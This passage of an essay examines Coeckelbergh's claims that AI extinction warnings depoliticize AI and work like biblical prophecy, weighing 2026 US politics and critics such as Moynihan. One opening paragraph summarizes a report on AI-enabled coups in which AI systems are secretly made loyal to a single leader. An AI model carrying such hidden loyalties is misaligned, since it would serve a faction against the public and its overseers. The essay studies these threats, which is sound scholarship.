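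A further difficulty for the claim that extinction talk hides power is that some risk proponents write mostly about power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group, perhaps the leaders of an AI company or a government, could use AI to seize control of a country. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. AI systems could replace those people, and someone might secretly make the systems loyal to one leader. The report therefore draws attention to the people who might seize power, rather than hiding them behind a machine.

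*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, describes a slower process. Governments and economies have served people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. If AI makes people unnecessary, these institutions may stop responding to them, even if no machine rebels. A follower of Coeckelbergh would agree with much of this, but might object that the paper makes the process seem to happen by itself, when particular companies and governments make the choices that drive it.

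Both works appeared after Bareis and colleagues ran their search, so they do not contradict its results. But they show that people can worry about existential risk and still consider who owns AI. Defenders of the depoliticization argument would have to narrow it to certain warnings, such as those that mention only a machine or come from people who sell AI.

Many risk proponents also want governments to have binding power over AI companies. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make decisions about AI, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Coeckelbergh rejected the letter, but he agreed with its signatories on this point. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, later helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill proposed an oversight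 board, mandatory safety tests and legal liability for the companies.

OpenAI opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it. Altman had signed the centre's warning about extinction, so his company's opposition gives some support to suspicion of him. But the centre had helped to write the bill and was trying to restrict the companies' freedom, which counts against suspecting everyone who signed.

Coeckelbergh's own proposals look surprisingly similar to those of people who warn of extinction. In his paper on global governance, he argues that national rules are not enough because AI's effects cross borders and people outside well-regulated countries deserve protection too. He considers the argument that without a global authority, countries will race to the bottom on safety and ethics. He also says his case does not depend on human-level AI or superintelligence, since bias, job losses, military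 uses and other problems are reason enough to act. He and those who warn of extinction could therefore support the same treaty for different reasons.

The global institutions Coeckelbergh proposes would also face the same objection. He complains that political institutions change more slowly than technology and says the world needs institutions that "can respond faster". His precedents include nuclear power and aviation, where specialists have great influence. If appeals to urgency and expertise depoliticize AI when risk proponents make them, they could do so in his proposal too. He replies that global governance can be democratic, but concedes that how to organize it is still a challenge and that the UN's earlier advisory body on AI was arguably too selective to be democratic enough.

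### The argument in 2026

By 2026, AI had become a matter of ordinary politics in the United States, whereas we would expect Americans to argue about it less if extinction warnings closed down public debate. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, which suggests that neither party had captured the issue.

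AI was also an issue in the November midterm elections. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI industry and supporters of stricter safety rules had rival campaign groups. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the pro-safety groups did well and the industry's did poorly, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, public fear of extinction did not prevent an open fight over who should control the companies.

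Decisions inside the government fit Coeckelbergh's account much better. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models until July. According to one analysis described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not disclose how the framework worked.

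Officials and companies are deciding which models the public may use under rules that citizens cannot see, which is a democratic deficit. But extinction warnings did not necessarily cause the secrecy. Governments often keep security matters secret, and export controls are a familiar national security tool. The arrangement also did not simply give executives more power, as Coeckelbergh feared in 2024, since the government forced a company to withdraw its products in June. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI when the new Congress meets in January, which would give elected representatives a chance to find out what the framework contains.

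## Do extinction warnings work like prophecy?

Coeckelbergh's third claim is about how people, including legislators who hold hearings on AI, decide whose predictions to believe. He and two colleagues argue that people who predict AI's future gain authority by speaking, usually without realizing it, like biblical prophets. He used the phrase "singularity prophets" as early as 2014 and helped develop the comparison into a theory in 2026.

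### From Frankenstein to "Artificial Religion"

The second chapter of *AI Ethics* (2020), "Superintelligence, Monsters, and the AI Apocalypse", discusses Frankenstein's monster. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, Coeckelbergh reads Mary Shelley's novel as a warning about modern technology that also drew on the science of its day, including the new technology of electricity. Ye's (2022) reading notes, *AI Ethics, Coeckelbergh*, record another theme of the chapter, that people who write about superintelligence often think in religious ways even when they try to reject religion. Neither point implies that the fears are groundless, and Shelley's novel, if anything, shows that a frightening story can draw on real science.

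A year later Coeckelbergh told Höller (2021), in *The Price of Freedom*, that two popular stories about AI, one in which machines take over and one in which they do all the work and leave everyone at leisure, both distract from political problems. He was already pairing doom with salvation, which became central to the later theory.

In 2025 Coeckelbergh published "Myth, Angst, and AI", whose subtitle describes a "Neo-Blumenbergian" framework for understanding how people think about technology. Hans Blumenberg thought that an overwhelming world filled early humans with shapeless anxiety, and that myths made this bearable by giving the danger names and stories. He thought people never outgrow the need, so they keep reworking old myths even in a scientific age. If he was right, a story about a rebellious machine could calm people as well as frighten them, because an enemy with a plan is easier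 to think about than a technology whose effects nobody can foresee.

Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*, calls the religious patterns behind Western thinking about machines the "grammar" of AI. The metaphor suggests that people can follow these patterns without noticing, as speakers follow rules of grammar they could not state. He also connects the patterns to the power of AI. The scholar of religion Inken Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, uses the same phrase differently, to mean that people come to credit chatbots with godlike qualities, such as omniscience, through everyday use.

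### How "prophetic memory" is supposed to work

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Amanda Lagerkvist studies media at Uppsala and Blaženka Scheuer studies the Old Testament at Lund. The paper grew largely out of Lagerkvist's research projects, so the theory is not Coeckelbergh's alone.

Lagerkvist and her co-authors use "prophetic memory" to mean a set of patterns for speaking and behaving that comes from the Bible and that people reuse without intending to. The underlying idea comes from the memory scholar Astrid Erll, who argues that societies keep repeating some patterns because hardly anyone notices them. A speaker therefore does not have to be religious to reuse them. Robert Geraci had already, in a 2010 book, compared AI writers such as Ray Kurzweil to the writers of apocalyptic texts. Lagerkvist and her co-authors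 add the claims about unconscious memory and about who profits from it.

They study social media posts, books, interviews and press reports, reading them closely, as biblical scholars read scripture. They first look for recurring themes, especially claims to "see" the future, and then ask what purposes those themes serve and what gains they bring.

One of Lagerkvist and colleagues' main examples is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns in *Nexus* (2024) that AI could extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in darkness. They compare this to a poem in which the prophet Jeremiah looks at the heavens and finds no light. Jeremiah was recalling the darkness before God created light in Genesis, as if creation were running backwards. They add that a prophet of doom was a hopeful sign in the Bible, because a God who still sent warnings had not given up on the people.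 Harari offers some hope too, since he thinks humans can still keep control of AI.

Harari denies that he is a prophet, and the authors answer that the prophet Amos denied being one too. This clever reply weakens their case, because if claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as prophetic, nothing a speaker says about himself could count against the comparison.

Their other main example is Sam Altman. In a 2022 interview, the investor Reid Hoffman asked him what businesses people could build on large language models, and Altman predicted a serious challenge to Google's search engine. The authors connect his words "we'll see in the coming years" with two Hebrew words for a prophet that mean "seer". In the full quotation, though, Altman says "I would guess", and "we'll see" refers only to the quality of future models. The authors admit that the remark may sound commonplace, but reply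 that what matters is who is speaking.

Altman's statements about danger and rescue give the authors better evidence. In February 2022 he wrote that people could build human-level AI, colonize space and cure all diseases, and the next year he signed the statement on extinction. At Davos in 2024 he said he had "a lot of empathy" for people who were nervous about companies like his, and that the only way through was to put the technology in people's hands. The authors see this as pastoral power, Michel Foucault's term for the authority of someone who protects people as a shepherd protects a flock. The reading is persuasive here because Altman shares his listeners' fear and then recommends his own company's product as the remedy.

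The mechanism can be reconstructed from the paper like this:

1. In a crisis, people look for guidance.
2. A speaker claims to see what is coming, or journalists and investors ask him to say what he sees.
3. He warns of ruin and offers a way to escape it.
4. Listeners accept him as a guide, which gives him influence over the future they prepare for.

### Who gains from the prophecies

The authors call the mixture of fear and hope "productive ambivalence" and think it is useful to the AI industry. Frightening talk makes the technology seem powerful enough to change the world, while people who can explain it make the change seem manageable. The authors say such stories "seem to attract more rather than less investment", and conclude that the industry bases its power and revenue on prophetic memory.

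They offer little evidence for this conclusion. They give no investment figures, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, as Swoboda and colleagues said in their reply to the distraction argument. One of their examples is Elon Musk, who told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that AI might destroy civilization. When he launched Tesla's armoured Cybertruck that November, he joked that the company had "the finest in Apocalypse technology". The authors treat the truck as a reassuring product for a world that AI has ended. But the joke did not mention AI, and Tesla had already unveiled the truck in 2019.

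The industry's interests also do not explain some of the speakers' warnings well. The authors describe their AI prophets as messengers of the industry and include Eliezer Yudkowsky among them, but he wrote in 2023 that everyone will die if development goes ahead, which a company could hardly use as an advertisement. He may have gained fame from his warnings, but that is a different interest from selling AI.

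It is also unclear whether prophecy gives a speaker authority or depends on authority the speaker already has. If Altman's remark about Google counts as prophecy because of who he is, then he already had authority, presumably because he ran OpenAI. Speaking like a prophet may have added to that authority or made no difference.

### What close reading can show

Close reading is good for finding resemblances that a word search would miss, such as the one between Harari's darkness and Genesis. But a few passages do not show how common the pattern is, and the authors chose theirs in a way that made finding it likely. They searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday", starting with men who were prominent in the international press in 2023. They then followed leads to older and newer texts, and favoured those that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to study.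 They say they did not aim to be comprehensive.

Larger studies use different methods. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts arguments about AI risk by speaker, so readers can see how many people made each one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still rare, but cites Fast and Horvitz, who studied 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. So fear and hope appear together well beyond a handful of famous men. This might mean the prophetic pattern is widespread, or only that a powerful technology gives people reasons for both.

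The authors would need a comparison group to tell these apart, and they have none. A central banker also describes a danger that others have not noticed, warns of hardship and recommends a remedy that her own institution controls. If her speeches matched the prophetic pattern as well as Altman's do, we would learn about forecasting in general from the pattern, and very little about AI.

Other scholars have found different religious patterns in the same talk. A writer for The Immanent Frame (2026) compares it to the revival meetings of nineteenth-century America, while Prohl finds the attributes of gods in it. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, comes closest to the theory of prophetic memory, since he also sees prophets of destruction who promise salvation. The resemblance to religion is more credible because several scholars see it. But because the same statements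 fit several religious models, their fit with the Hebrew prophets is weak evidence that memory of those prophets shaped them.

The investor Peter Thiel complicates the theory in another way, because he deliberately uses the Bible against a man who warns of extinction. The authors list Thiel among their AI prophets and say that none of these people explicitly connect themselves with Jewish or Christian prophecy. Yet according to RealClearReligion's *Thiel’s ‘Antichrist’ Obsession* (2025), Thiel said in lectures in San Francisco that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. The lectures came after the material the authors studied, which runs only to 2024.

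The theory is about influence on audiences, but the study has no data on how audiences respond. Researchers could test the theory by showing one group Harari's sentence about darkness and another group a plain statement that AI might kill everyone, attributing both to him, and asking each group how much they trust him. If the theory is right, the first group should trust him more, and the gap should be smaller among people who grew up in cultures with little biblical influence.

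### Why origins do not settle the matter

Warnings about AI could be true even if every one of them followed a biblical pattern. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of later evidence, not the daydream. Similarly, the soundness of Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on what his culture had taught him about the end of the world.

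Warnings about climate change and nuclear war often take the form of prophecy too. Scientists say that a catastrophe is coming and that people can avoid it by changing their ways. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, notes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics for roughly this reason. Anyone who rejected AI warnings for sounding like prophecy would have to reject the climate and nuclear warnings as well.

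Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote an essay answering people who call the AI debate a secular religion. He concedes a lot to them. Medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what God chooses to do, and Moynihan thinks this resembles the modern distinction between a superintelligence that might do anything and one that respects human interests. Despite such parallels, he insists that the risks are real.

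He also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. In a religious apocalypse, history reaches its goal and moral order triumphs. After extinction, the physical universe continues with nobody in it to care about right and wrong. This counts against reading Harari as a prophet like Jeremiah, because Jeremiah's ruined land is God's judgement on a people who might repent, while Harari's dark universe has no judge.

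Moynihan draws on Blumenberg, whose ideas Coeckelbergh also uses. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was only a disguised form of the Christian hope for the end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that people came to believe in progress partly because the promised end kept failing to arrive. He thought progress filled a role that religion had left empty, but was a new idea with its own justification. So a follower of Blumenberg can accept that extinction warnings fill an old religious role, but still has to examine the evidence for them.

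The origins of a warning do matter if people find it convincing mainly because it sounds familiar, since the number of people who believe it is then weak evidence that it is true. That is a reason to give less weight to polls and lists of famous signatories, and more to the arguments.

### If the theory only explains influence

The stated aim of *Prophetic memory* is to give AI's leading figures a better understanding of their own practices, though calling them "pastoral bros" is unlikely to help. The paper does not claim to have refuted the extinction warnings. It ends with the biblical tests for a false prophet, one of which is whether the predictions come true, and concludes that only this test will reveal the true AI prophets.

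Whether a prediction comes true is a poor test of a warning. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall, but the city survives because the people heed his warning and repent. The test couldn't confirm a prediction of human extinction anyway, because nobody would be left to apply it.

As an explanation of influence, the theory is more useful for judging promises of rescue than warnings. Moynihan, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar point. He worries that some people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to give final answers to all of humanity's questions, and want to make those answers permanent without further debate. He traces this to the Christian hope for a thousand years of happiness on earth. Coeckelbergh also has a political reason to object, because citizens would have nothing left to decide.

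The theory also applies to optimists. The authors count Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with machines as prophecy, and cite Marc Andreessen's claim that AI will save the world. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky less because he sounds like a prophet should trust Andreessen less too. Coeckelbergh also fits the pattern. He warns of a coming technofascism and recommends democratic control of AI as the way out. Newspapers and the United Nations ask him for guidance in a worrying time.
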